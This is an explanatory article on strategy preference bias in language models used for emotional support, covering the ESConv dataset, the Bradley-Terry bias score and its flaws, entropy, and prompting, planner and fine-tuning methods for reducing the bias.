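# Reducing the strategy preference bias of language models in emotional support through prompting and fine-tuning

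## What emotional support strategies are and how language models choose among them

Emotional support conversation is a language technology task in which a program talks with a person in distress, the help-seeker, and tries to reduce that distress and help the person cope with its cause. The supporter is whoever replies to the help-seeker, whether a program or a human. In each reply, the supporter makes a conversational move, such as asking a question, naming a feeling or offering advice, which researchers call a support strategy. Language models acting as supporters tend to rely on one or two strategies, especially reassurance, while trained people vary theirs.

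*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents two conversations about a friend's drinking problem, one with a small version of the general-purpose chatbot BlenderBot and one with a copy trained on examples of good support. The untrained chatbot replied that it was difficult but "I'm sure you can find a way", and it offered more of the same when the help-seeker described a deep sadness. Some turns later, the help-seeker complained, "I thought you are here to help me?" The trained copy asked where the friend drank. The help-seeker answered that he worked from home and drank almost around the clock, and later revealed that the help-seeker was the one who walked to the shop every day to buy the drink, while the neighbours drew their own conclusions. Reassurance in the first reply could not have addressed any of these circumstances.

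### The ESConv scheme

Liu and colleagues focused on the support that friends, relatives and peers give each other, rather than professional counselling. To suit untrained supporters, they adapted Clara Hill's helping skills theory, which divides helping into exploration, insight and action. They replaced insight with comforting because insight requires the helper to reinterpret the other person's behaviour and feelings, which they judged too difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers. They also dropped challenging, a skill in which the helper points out irrational beliefs.

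An emotional support conversation has three stages. In exploration, the supporter finds out what the problem is. In comforting, they express empathy and understanding. In action, they help the person do something about the problem. Conversations usually follow that order, but supporters may go back or skip ahead. Within these stages, supporters use eight strategies, including a catch-all for anything the other seven don't cover.

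| Strategy | What the supporter does | Example from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the person spell out the problem | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the person's account more briefly, so that they see it more clearly | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." |
| Reflection of feelings | Names and describes what the person feels | "I understand how anxious you are." |
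| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "I feel the same way!" |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the person's strengths and encourages them | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without giving orders | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | A remark that sleep before an exam helps students |
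| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything not listed above | "I am glad to help you!" |

Liu and colleagues used this scheme to build ESConv, the dataset that most of the work described below relies on. *Before and After ChatGPT*, a review of the field, counted 330 citations of ESConv by June 2025.

Crowdworkers wrote both sides of the ESConv conversations. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed a tutorial that taught the stages and strategies one at a time. Help-seekers first filled in a survey giving their problem, their emotion, its strength from 1 to 5, and a description of the situation in their own words. About three quarters of the conversations concerned something the help-seeker was going through at the time. Supporters had to pick a strategy from the list before writing each message, so most labels reflect what the writer meant to do, which is better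 than having someone else guess afterward. Other trained workers rechecked 2,545 of the 14,855 supporter messages, and the researchers revised 139 labels by hand.

The first release held 1,053 conversations, averaging about 30 messages each, and the current one holds 1,300. Average distress fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it, but this drop somewhat overstates how much the supporters helped, because improvement was one of the criteria the researchers used to choose which conversations to keep. The "human" standard in this research comes from a few hundred briefly trained crowdworkers, not clinicians. They saw a menu of eight strategies at every turn, which may have led them to vary their strategies more than people comforting a friend would.

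ESConv is small, and hiring people to write more dialogues is expensive. In *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead. They gave it 87 seed dialogues as examples and had it write both sides of new conversations, including the strategy labels. They then used the first thousand of these as new examples and repeated the process. Human reviewers checked each round and found that fewer than 10% of the dialogues needed adjusting. The resulting dataset, ExTES, has 11,177 dialogues and 16 strategies, and it covers 36 kinds of situation, compared with ESConv's five. ChatGPT cost about $210.

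The strategy labels in ExTES are already skewed. Emotional validation, affirmation and empathetic statements together account for 45.4% of the labels, while clarification, the closest match to ESConv's "question" strategy, accounts for 2.9%. This comparison is rough because the two datasets' strategy lists do not correspond one to one. Still, a model that scores well on ExTES has partly learned to match ChatGPT's choice of strategies.

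### Picking a strategy, then writing the reply

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, stated the task as two steps. Let $I$ be the background from the help-seeker's survey, $C$ the dialogue so far and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The model picks a strategy $S$, then writes a reply $R$ that depends on it:

$$S \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, C)$$

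$$R \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, C, S)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from". The model gives each of the eight strategies a probability based on the background and the dialogue, then draws one according to those probabilities. In practice, the prompt lists the strategies with their definitions, describes the help-seeker's problem and supplies the dialogue, and the model outputs the name of a strategy followed by a message. Kang and colleagues found that the message generally fitted the named strategy, but not always. In one case, ChatGPT was told to give information and wrote something else.

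When a model uses each strategy matters, as well as how varied its strategies are. Liu and colleagues had people chat with two versions of their trained BlenderBot, one that predicted a strategy for each turn and one that picked strategies at random in the same proportions as the human supporters. Across 100 conversations, participants preferred the version that predicted strategies, 56 to 36.

### How lopsided the choices are

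Kang and colleagues ran 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 4,833 samples from ESConv. The prompt defined the strategies but contained no worked examples. The table gives the percentage of turns that used each strategy.

| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
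| Self-disclosure | 12.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1 | 20.7 | 7.6 |
| Information | 11.9 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Others | 5.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Human supporters asked a question in about one turn in six, while GPT-4 did so in about one in seventy. Four fifths of GPT-4's turns offered reassurance or suggestions. Kang and colleagues call this uneven use of strategies "preference bias" and measure it with a bias score.

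The models were also poor at predicting which strategy the human had used. GPT-4 matched the human label 22.1% of the time and ChatGPT 20.5%, against 12.6% for random choice. The comparison with random choice overstates their skill, since always answering "affirmation and reassurance" would have matched 17.9% of the human labels.

A low score here does not only reflect errors, because more than one strategy can suit a given moment and the label records only what one crowdworker did. But harmless disagreement would probably be spread across the eight strategies, and these choices are concentrated on one. The preference also varies by model. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, asked questions in 19.6% of turns and used affirmation in 32.0%. Its prompt included two worked examples, so its differences from GPT-4 may not be due to the model alone.

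The shortage of questions does most harm at the start of a conversation. In the ESConv samples that Kang and colleagues assigned to the exploration stage, questions made up 24.8% of human turns and affirmation 7.6%. They assigned stages partly from the strategies in neighbouring turns, so their method accounts for some of this difference. In their exploration examples, models outside the LLaMA2 family tended to offer empathy before they had learned enough to know what to empathize with. The psychologists who assessed the replies said ChatGPT used too many affirmations.

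These models are all old now, but newer ones also favor certain strategies. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark in which people and 16 newer models continued the same support conversations, sorted the replies into 15 strategies. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families all relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. They used the strategies less evenly than people did, with a standard deviation of usage rates across strategies of roughly 21 to 23, compared with 16.33 for people. Because this measure differs from Kang and colleagues' bias score, the results can't be used to determine whether the bias has shrunk since 2023.

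Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, had recent models write entire crisis-line conversations. The two most common strategies made up 66.6% of the counsellor's turns with GPT-6.1 Sol, 71.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In ESConv, questions and affirmation make up 43.8% by their labels. Their comparison figure of 34.6% appears to be the sum of affirmation and suggestions instead. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models wrote both sides of the conversation rather than responding to someone. The prompt also told the counsellor to validate feelings, so some of the preference came from the instructions.

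### Where outside guidance enters

Outside guidance is information or training signal that the model does not produce itself. In self-refinement, by contrast, the model revises its own reply without new information. Outside guidance can affect the two steps above by adding to the model's input, letting another model choose $S$, or changing $\theta$.

Adding to the prompt takes the fewest resources because it leaves the model unchanged. The prompt can include few-shot examples, each containing a dialogue, the strategy a human picked and the message that followed. It can also include additional knowledge. Kang and colleagues used COMET, a model that generates commonsense inferences about what a person in a given situation is likely to feel, want or need.

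A strategy planner is a separate model, with parameters $\theta'$, that takes over the choice:

$$S \sim P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid I, C)$$

The main model then writes a reply using the strategy the planner chose. The planner can be much smaller than the model it directs. Kang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B as a planner, and PPDPP, one of the systems tested in *Simulating Before Planning* (2025), uses RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. This arrangement suits models that companies offer only through an interface, because outsiders cannot change the parameters $\theta$.

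Where researchers do have access to the parameters, they can train the supporter directly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce labelled replies. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, write $h_i$ for the dialogue history and $\tilde{y}_i$ for the human reply with its strategy label in front, and minimise

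$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid h_i)$$

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the strategy the human supporter chose and the response they wrote. It does not account for whether another strategy would have been second-best or terrible.

Preference optimisation supplies that distinction by training the model on pairs of outputs for the same point in a conversation, one better and one worse. For the friend who drinks, the better output might be a question about when and where, and the worse one might be an assurance that everything will be fine. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one.

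In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward used by Zhou and colleagues includes agreement with the human's strategy and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Other researchers take the reward from a simulated user, a language model that plays the help-seeker.

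Real systems combine these methods. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains one model to plan and another to write, each by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimization (DPO).

Researchers disagree about what causes strategy preference bias and therefore about how to reduce it. Kang and colleagues hold that models cannot correct the bias by themselves and need external help. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, attribute it to training on a single correct reply, which hides the trade-offs between strategies, and propose training on comparisons at each turn instead. Zhang and colleagues think that learning to plan and learning to write interfere with each other. Zhou and colleagues trace the bias to gaps in what a model learned before fine-tuning, and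 think training should treat cases that the model's knowledge partly covers differently from cases it doesn't cover at all.

By contrast, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* that some outside guidance causes the strategy bias it is meant to reduce. They tested four dialogue planners in three domains, found that every one favoured a narrow set of strategies, and identified the simulated users as the main cause.

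Strategy preference bias may do less harm than the efforts to reduce it suggest. Human raters in *HEART* preferred the model's reply to the human's in 46.8% of direct comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, although they read one reply at a time and were not in distress themselves.

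## How strategy preference bias is measured

Kang and colleagues calculate their bias score, $B$, from a model's mistakes. Whenever the model picks a different strategy from the one the human supporter used, they count a win for the model's pick over the human's. The model favours a strategy that wins much more often than it loses. The Bradley-Terry model turns these wins and losses into ratings. Ernst Zermelo devised the method in 1929 to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

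### From mistakes to a score

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of turns in which the model chose strategy $i$ and the human had used strategy $j$. Each strategy has a strength $p_i$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that when the language model confuses $i$ with $j$, it errs towards $i$ with probability

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The task is to find the strengths that make the observed mistakes most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the mistakes and taking the logarithm gives

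$$\log P = \sum_{ij} w_{ij} \log \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

At the maximum, the slope with respect to every $p_i$ is zero:

$$\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j w_{ij} - \sum_j \frac{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}{p_i + p_j} = 0$$

In general no closed formula solves these equations, so a program has to guess the strengths and then improve them. Kang and colleagues use an update rule from Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, which reaches the same answer as Zermelo's method but sometimes more than a hundred times faster. Newman regrouped the terms above to get

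$$p_i' = \frac{G_i}{L_i}, \qquad G_i = \sum_j \frac{p_j}{p_i + p_j}\, w_{ij}, \qquad L_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}}{p_i + p_j}$$

where $p_i'$ is the improved value. The numerator $G_i$ adds up the mistakes in favour of strategy $i$, and a mistake counts for more if the strategy it displaced is a strong one. The denominator $L_i$ adds up the mistakes against $i$.

Kang and colleagues start every strength at 1 and apply the rule 20 times, dividing by the geometric mean after each pass. They then scale the strengths so that their average is 1. The bias score is the standard deviation of the $N$ strengths:

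$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - 1)^2}$$

Suppose there are only two strategies, reassurance and question. A model wrongly reassures 30 times where the human asked a question, and asks a question 10 times where the human reassured. Both strengths start at 1. For reassurance, the numerator is $30 \times 1/2 = 15$ and the denominator is $10/2 = 5$, so its strength becomes 3. Newman's method updates one strength at a time, using the latest values of the others. For question, the numerator is therefore $10 \times 3/4 = 7.5$ and the denominator is $30/4 = 7.5$, so its strength stays at 1. Scaled to average 1, the strengths are 1.5 and 0.5. Each is 0.5 away from the average, so $B = 0.5$.

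The ratio of the strengths, three to one, matches the ratio of the mistakes. With eight strategies the match is no longer exact, because one set of strengths has to fit 28 pairs at once. These are the strengths that Kang and colleagues found for the three models whose choices they broke down by strategy:

| Strategy | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
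| Restatement or paraphrasing | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Reflection of feelings | 0.92 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 4.26 | 4.49 | 1.88 |
| Providing suggestions | 1.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Others | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.18 |

The standard deviations of these columns are 1.35, 1.38 and 0.47. The values for ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B match the scores Kang and colleagues report. ChatGPT's strengths for affirmation and question imply that when it confused the two, it wrongly chose affirmation about 97% of the time.

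A strategy's strength depends on which strategies the model confused with each other as well as on how often it chose them, so a strength above 1 does not always mean that the model overused the strategy. For example, LLaMA2-70B chose "others" in 4.7% of turns, compared with 5.2% for the human supporters, but its strength for "others" is 1.18. A strategy can lose slightly more often than it wins and still have an above-average strength if it mostly loses to strong strategies.

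The score is also much more sensitive to overuse than to underuse. A strength can't fall below 0, so an unused strategy adds at most 1 to the sum of squares under the root, while a single overused strategy can add up to 49. Affirmation accounts for about four fifths of ChatGPT's sum. Question accounts for only about a twentieth, although ChatGPT asked questions one twelfth as often as the human supporters did. The individual strengths are therefore more informative than $B$ about a lack of questions.

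### What a guesser would score

Correct choices have no effect on $B$. When the model and the human pick the same strategy, the formula compares that strategy with itself, so the probability is one half whatever the strategy's strength. The model in the two-strategy example would have scored 0.5 whether it made its 40 mistakes in 50 turns or in 5,000, although in 5,000 turns it would have used the strategies in almost the same proportions as the humans. So $B$ measures how one-sided a model's mistakes are, which is not quite the same as how unevenly it uses the strategies.

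A model can therefore get a perfect score without reading the conversation. Suppose a program picks strategies at random, but in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. If humans ask questions in 13% of turns and reassure in 18%, the program will ask where the human reassured in $0.13 \times 0.18$ of all turns, and reassure where the human asked in $0.18 \times 0.13$. These shares are equal, as they are for every other pair of strategies, so all the strengths stay at 1 and $B = 0$, apart from sampling noise.

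A program that chooses each of the eight strategies with equal probability does worse, even though its choices are evenly spread. It often chooses a rare strategy wrongly but seldom misses one, because a rare strategy is seldom the correct choice. Its Bradley-Terry strengths are exactly inversely proportional to the strategies' shares of the human labels. With the shares in Kang and colleagues' test set, that gives $B \approx 0.91$.

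Most of the uniform guesser's score comes from one label, "others". Kang and colleagues deliberately kept this label scarce because they considered it less relevant to emotional support, and it makes up only 2.6% of the test set. The uniform guesser's strength is 3.37 for "others" and below 1 for every other strategy. Repeating the calculation with only the other seven strategies lowers the score to 0.22.

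The same guesser would also get different scores on different samples of ESConv. Calculated from the definition, its score would be 0.47 on the first release of the dataset, where Liu and colleagues report that "others" makes up 18.1% of the labels. It would also score 0.47 on the 4,833 samples for which Kang and colleagues list the human proportions, with "others" at 5.2%. A $B$ of 0.9 in one paper and 0.5 in another may therefore describe the same behaviour, so comparisons between methods are only safe within one test set.

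### The ceiling

The largest possible score depends on the number of strategies. If one strategy has all the strength, then its scaled value is $N$ and the others are 0, so

$$B_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{(N-1)^2 + (N-1)}{N}} = \sqrt{N-1}$$

The maximum bias score is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ for the eight strategies of ESConv and $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$ for the sixteen of ExTES, so a score of 2 is closer to the maximum on ESConv than on ExTES.

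A model that always reassures would reach the ceiling, but a much better model might too. A strategy only needs to win at least once and never lose, which means that the model picks it at least once where the human used another strategy and always picks it where the human did. The denominator of Newman's formula is then zero, so the strategy's strength is infinite. Newman points out that a player who wins every game reaches infinite strength in a single step.

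The data do not meet a condition that the method requires. Newman explains that the likelihood has a maximum only if the network of wins is "strongly connected", meaning that a chain of wins leads from every player to every other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states the same requirement for a unique solution.

A model can make many mistakes among seven strategies, all perfectly balanced, and still score 2.65, the same as a model that reassures at every turn. This happens if it never misses "others" and wrongly chooses "others" exactly once. The case is extreme, but "others" is so rare that a model could get close to this by luck.

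The reported score may depend on how the program is written. If the counts include correct choices, the formula doesn't divide by zero, but the favoured strategy's strength keeps rising with each iteration, so the result depends on when the program stops. Several published scores are at or near the maximum and are best read as signs of a preference too one-sided to estimate, rather than as exact quantities.

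Newman's remedy is to assume beforehand that extreme strengths are unlikely. The assumption he suggests has the same effect as giving each strategy one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. In the example with a single wrong "others", this would lower the score from 2.65 to about 0.3. Kang and colleagues' formula has no such correction.

### Reading the score beside accuracy

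Because correct choices drop out of $B$, it needs a companion that measures them. Kang and colleagues use the macro F1 score. For each strategy, precision is the share of the model's picks that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's uses that the model also picked. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

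Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eight strategies, so a rare strategy counts as much as a common one. For each stage of the conversation, Kang and colleagues also report a weighted average, which counts common strategies more.

The two scores together separate cases that $B$ alone does not. The values below are calculations for imaginary models on Kang and colleagues' test set:

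| Imaginary model | $B$ | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the human | 0 | 100 |
| Guesses in the human proportions | 0 | 12.5 |
| Guesses all strategies equally often | 0.91 | 11.9 |
| Always reassures | 2.65 | 3.8 |

When Kang and colleagues added commonsense inferences from COMET to ChatGPT's prompt, $B$ fell from 1.38 to 0.95, but macro F1 also fell, from 13.50 to 12.78, close to the 12.21 they measured for random choice. On these two measures, ChatGPT with COMET looks much like a uniform guesser. It may not have been guessing, since different patterns of mistakes can produce the same two scores, but the fall in $B$ is not evidence that it chose strategies better.

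Zhang and colleagues report a similar case. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to reason about the help-seeker's emotions before replying. Its $B$ fell from 2.17 to 1.87, but its macro F1 also fell, from 8.06 to 6.63.

Kang and colleagues argue that preference and accuracy are linked, because models do best on the strategies they prefer. For each of eight models, they compared the preference strength of each strategy with its F1 score, and found correlations from 0.600 for LLaMA2-7B to 0.943 for Mistral-7B. These correlations partly result from how F1 is calculated, since a strategy that a model never picks has an F1 of zero, however well the model understands the conversation. The imaginary model that always reassures would have a correlation of exactly 1 despite having no skill. The correlations do support the narrower point that a heavily skewed model will do badly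 in the stages where people use the strategies it neglects.

### Entropy as an alternative

Huang and colleagues report $B$ together with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of choices is. If $f_i$ is the share of turns in which the model uses strategy $i$, then

$$E = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

With eight strategies, $E$ ranges from 0 bits, when the model always makes the same choice, to 3 bits, when it uses all eight equally. Calculated from the proportions that Kang and colleagues list, $E$ is 2.91 for the human supporters, 2.71 for LLaMA2-70B, 1.78 for ChatGPT and 1.73 for GPT-4. GPT-4 is slightly more biased than ChatGPT by entropy, but slightly less biased by $B$.

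Entropy does not use the human labels, so it is convenient for conversations that a model conducts by itself, where there is no human choice for each turn. But a model could swap its rates for questions and pleasantries and keep the same entropy. The uniform guesser also gets the best possible value, better than the humans. The spread of usage rates in *HEART* has the same limitation.

The two measures can give conflicting results, so whether a method appears to reduce bias can depend on which one researchers use. Huang and colleagues tested GDPZero, a planner that looks ahead through possible continuations of the conversation before choosing a strategy. With GPT-4.1 in emotional support, GDPZero lowered $B$ from 1.38 to 1.20, which suggests less bias. But entropy also fell, from 1.32 to 0.61, which means the planner's choices became far more concentrated. When they instead prompted GPT-4.1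 to reason about its strategy first, $B$ stayed at 1.38 and entropy rose to 1.63.

### How much the score varies between samples

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the skew might be an accident of sampling. They drew four random subsets of 500 turns from their test set and calculated the strengths separately for each:

| Strategy | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 | Subset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
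| Question | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 0.57 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| Reflection of feelings | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Self-disclosure | 1.43 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Providing suggestions | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.68 |
| Information | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Others | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

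Five of the eight strategies stay on the same side of 1 throughout. The model consistently favoured questions, suggestions and "others" over reassurance and information, nearly the reverse of ChatGPT's pattern in 2023. In the first subset, it asked 135 questions, compared with 110 by the humans, and gave reassurance 50 times, compared with 85.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias is stable and intrinsic to the model. Its direction looks stable, but its size varies more. For the same model, the standard deviations of the four columns are 0.36, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.48, so the highest is 1.7 times the lowest. Methods compared on the same turns share some of this noise, and a full test set has less of it than 500 turns. Even so, a difference of a few hundredths is too small to rank methods. Zhang and colleagues report such a difference, 0.26 against 0.28, for two ways of training Llama 3.1.

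Resampling also cannot show that the cause lies in the model, because any systematic error in the human labels would appear in the same way in all four subsets.

### One right answer per turn

Both $B$ and macro F1 count only the human's strategy as correct. Suppose that in some set of turns a question and a reassurance would be equally good, and that human supporters chose each half the time. A model that picks between them at random will differ from the human in about half the turns, which lowers its macro F1 even though it never makes a bad choice. $B$ penalizes the model less, because the mismatches balance out and leave $B$ close to 0.

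A model that reassures in all 100 turns also never makes a bad choice when each turn is judged alone. But all 50 of the choices counted as mistakes are reassurance, so its $B$ is 1, the maximum for two strategies. Whether it deserves a bad score depends on whether the turns come from many conversations or one. A hundred different people might each be content with reassurance, but one person who got nothing else for an hour probably wouldn't be.

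ESConv records only one supporter's choice of strategy for each message, so it is hard to tell how often several strategies would have been suitable. When Liu and colleagues checked the labels, they re-examined only those that more than 75% of reviewers disagreed with. They changed 139 labels, about 5% of those reviewed, but this figure excludes cases where half the reviewers would have chosen a different strategy.

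Judgements of whole replies give some indirect evidence. Three licensed psychology experts rated 100 dialogues for Zhang and colleagues, and their agreement on four qualities, including empathy and helpfulness, ranged from 0.368 to 0.421, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a majority vote loses information because people with different experiences react differently to the same supportive reply. They instead trained a model on the spread of judgements from two to four experts per reply. Researchers could label strategies similarly, by having several people mark every strategy they would accept.

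Supporters also combine strategies. Liu and colleagues encouraged them to send several messages in a row if they wanted to use more than one. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found more than one strategy in 2,525 of 13,767 ESConv responses, or 18%, and as many as seven in one response. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 17.7%. In one of its examples, a supporter describes their own struggles, reassures the help-seeker and then asks a question.

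Bai and colleagues argue that the usual test handles these turns badly. It splits them up and asks for one strategy at a time, so the model sometimes has to continue a message that the supporter has already begun. A prompted model is not told that it is continuing a message, and it writes a new reply instead. A single label can also hide part of what a model does. If the model labels its reply as reassurance but ends it with a question, the test does not count the question.

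When Bai and colleagues let models choose several strategies per reply, no single strategy dominated. Most of the models often reassured, reflected feelings, asked questions and made suggestions, and DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did. Bai and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses earlier researchers found may come from how the task was defined. The result weakens the case that models can't vary their strategies, but it doesn't show that allowing several strategies was the only cause, because Bai and colleagues also left the strategy definitions out of the prompt, added two examples and used mostly newer models. They also counted total uses, which go up for almost every strategy when replies get longer.

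They suspect that many dialogues have several valid sequences of strategies. One reason is that people gave the lowest ratings to the trained model that best matched the human sequences, although the overall ratings of their three trained models did not differ significantly.

Accuracy is harder to score when a reply can use several strategies. Bai and colleagues use the exact match rate, which gives credit only if the model produces the human's whole sequence of strategies in the right order, and a more lenient measure, the Levenshtein ratio, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. On Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 matched the exact sequence in 0.67% of turns, compared with 12.85% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.15% for Qwen3-235B. The gap was much smaller on the Levenshtein ratio, where GPT-5 scored 12.26 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.61.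 The difference in length from the human replies was more than twice as large for GPT-5 as for DeepSeek-R1, so GPT-5's near-zero exact match rate may largely reflect how much it wrote.

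## The case that examples, added knowledge and a separate planner reduce the bias

Kang and colleagues argue that a language model working alone makes its strategy preference bias worse, and that outside guidance reduces it. They tested three methods of each kind on ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B, and scored each on $B$ and on macro F1, their measure of strategy accuracy. They call the two groups "self-contact" and "external-contact", after the contact hypothesis, a theory in social psychology that prejudice between groups falls when their members meet.

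### Six methods on two models

The self-contact methods give the model extra steps but no extra information. With Direct-Refine, the model writes a strategy and a reply, and is then asked to refine both. With Self-Refine, the model writes feedback on its first attempt before refining it. With Emotional-CoT, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, the model describes the help-seeker's state before it picks a strategy.

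The external methods differ in how directly they deal with strategy. COMET generates inferences about the help-seeker, and a second model discards those unrelated to the conversation. The rest go into the prompt as ordinary sentences, with a note that the supporter model should ignore them if they are misleading. Neither the inferences nor the note mentions strategies. Each few-shot example includes the strategy that a human supporter chose, and the planner, a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, outputs the strategy to use.

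| Method | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT $B$ | LLaMA2-70B accuracy | LLaMA2-70B $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.50 | 1.38 | 14.55 | 0.47 |
| Direct-Refine | 13.40 | 1.60 | 13.17 | 0.59 |
| Self-Refine | 12.37 | 1.53 | 13.15 | 0.55 |
| Emotional-CoT | 9.55 | 1.56 | 12.73 | 0.53 |
| COMET | 12.78 | 0.95 | 14.53 | 0.51 |
| Four examples | 16.91 | 0.82 | 15.14 | 0.44 |
| Strategy planner | 21.09 | 0.36 | 21.09 | 0.36 |

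All three self-contact methods raised $B$ and lowered accuracy on both models. When Kang and colleagues had ChatGPT refine its replies repeatedly, each round strengthened its preference for the strategies it already favoured and weakened its preference for the ones it neglected. That makes sense if the same tendencies shape the first draft and the revision. For example, a model that usually reassures people will probably try to improve a reply by adding reassurance.

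On ChatGPT, the external methods worked better the more directly they dealt with strategy. COMET lowered the bias $B$ the least, examples lowered it more, and the planner lowered it the most, by about three quarters. The examples and the planner also raised accuracy, but COMET did not.

The LLaMA2-70B results are weaker. COMET slightly raised $B$ and did not change accuracy, and examples made little difference. One reason is that LLaMA2-70B already had two examples in its prompt, because open models often failed to follow the output format without them. "Four examples" therefore means two more than the baseline, and there is no score for LLaMA2-70B without guidance.

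Kang and colleagues also scored each stage of the conversation separately, using the weighted F1. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Method | Exploration | Comforting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.23 | 19.57 | 17.97 |
| Self-Refine | 9.55 | 20.56 | 16.77 |
| COMET | 12.81 | 17.00 | 13.42 |
| Four examples | 14.51 | 18.24 | 21.09 |
| Strategy planner | 22.59 | 20.46 | 23.77 |

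The planner more than doubled accuracy in the exploration stage, where ChatGPT suffered most from asking too few questions. Kang and colleagues consider this stage important because a supporter who doesn't learn what is wrong can't do much in the later stages. Adding COMET brought the scores for the three stages closer together, but mostly because the comforting and action scores fell. LLaMA2-70B's best initial score was in exploration, at 19.12, and the self-contact methods lowered it to between 11.69 and 15.18.

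### Added knowledge

With COMET, ChatGPT scored about the same as a program that guesses, so its lower $B$ is poor evidence that it chose strategies better. Wan, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *EmoDynamiX*, got a similar result with a different kind of knowledge. They ran an emotion-recognition model over the conversation and put its labels in the prompt. On ESConv, ChatGPT's $B$ fell from 0.88 to 0.77, but its accuracy also fell, from 18.14 to 16.50. On AnnoMI, a set of 133 counselling conversations labelled by experts, $B$ fell from 1.21 to 0.89 and accuracy from 20.31 to 16.17. With LLaMA3-70B, the emotion labels raised $B$ on both datasets.

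Added knowledge did not help trained systems much either. MISC, an older support system, uses COMET's inferences, and KEMI uses knowledge from specific past cases. Wan and colleagues measured how well each predicted the human's strategy on ESConv. MISC scored 20.91 with a $B$ of 0.89, and KEMI scored 24.69 with a $B$ of 0.86. A plain RoBERTa classifier, trained on the dialogues with no added knowledge, beat both with 25.04 and 0.68. The comparison slightly disadvantages MISC and KEMI, which also have to write replies. But it fits Wan and colleagues' explanation that commonsense inferences are too general to capture what a particular person feels.

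### What examples change

Most of the benefit of examples came from the first two. Kang and colleagues varied the number in ChatGPT's prompt from none to sixteen:

| Examples | Accuracy | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.50 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 14.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16.98 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 16.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 16.61 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 16.90 | 1.14 |

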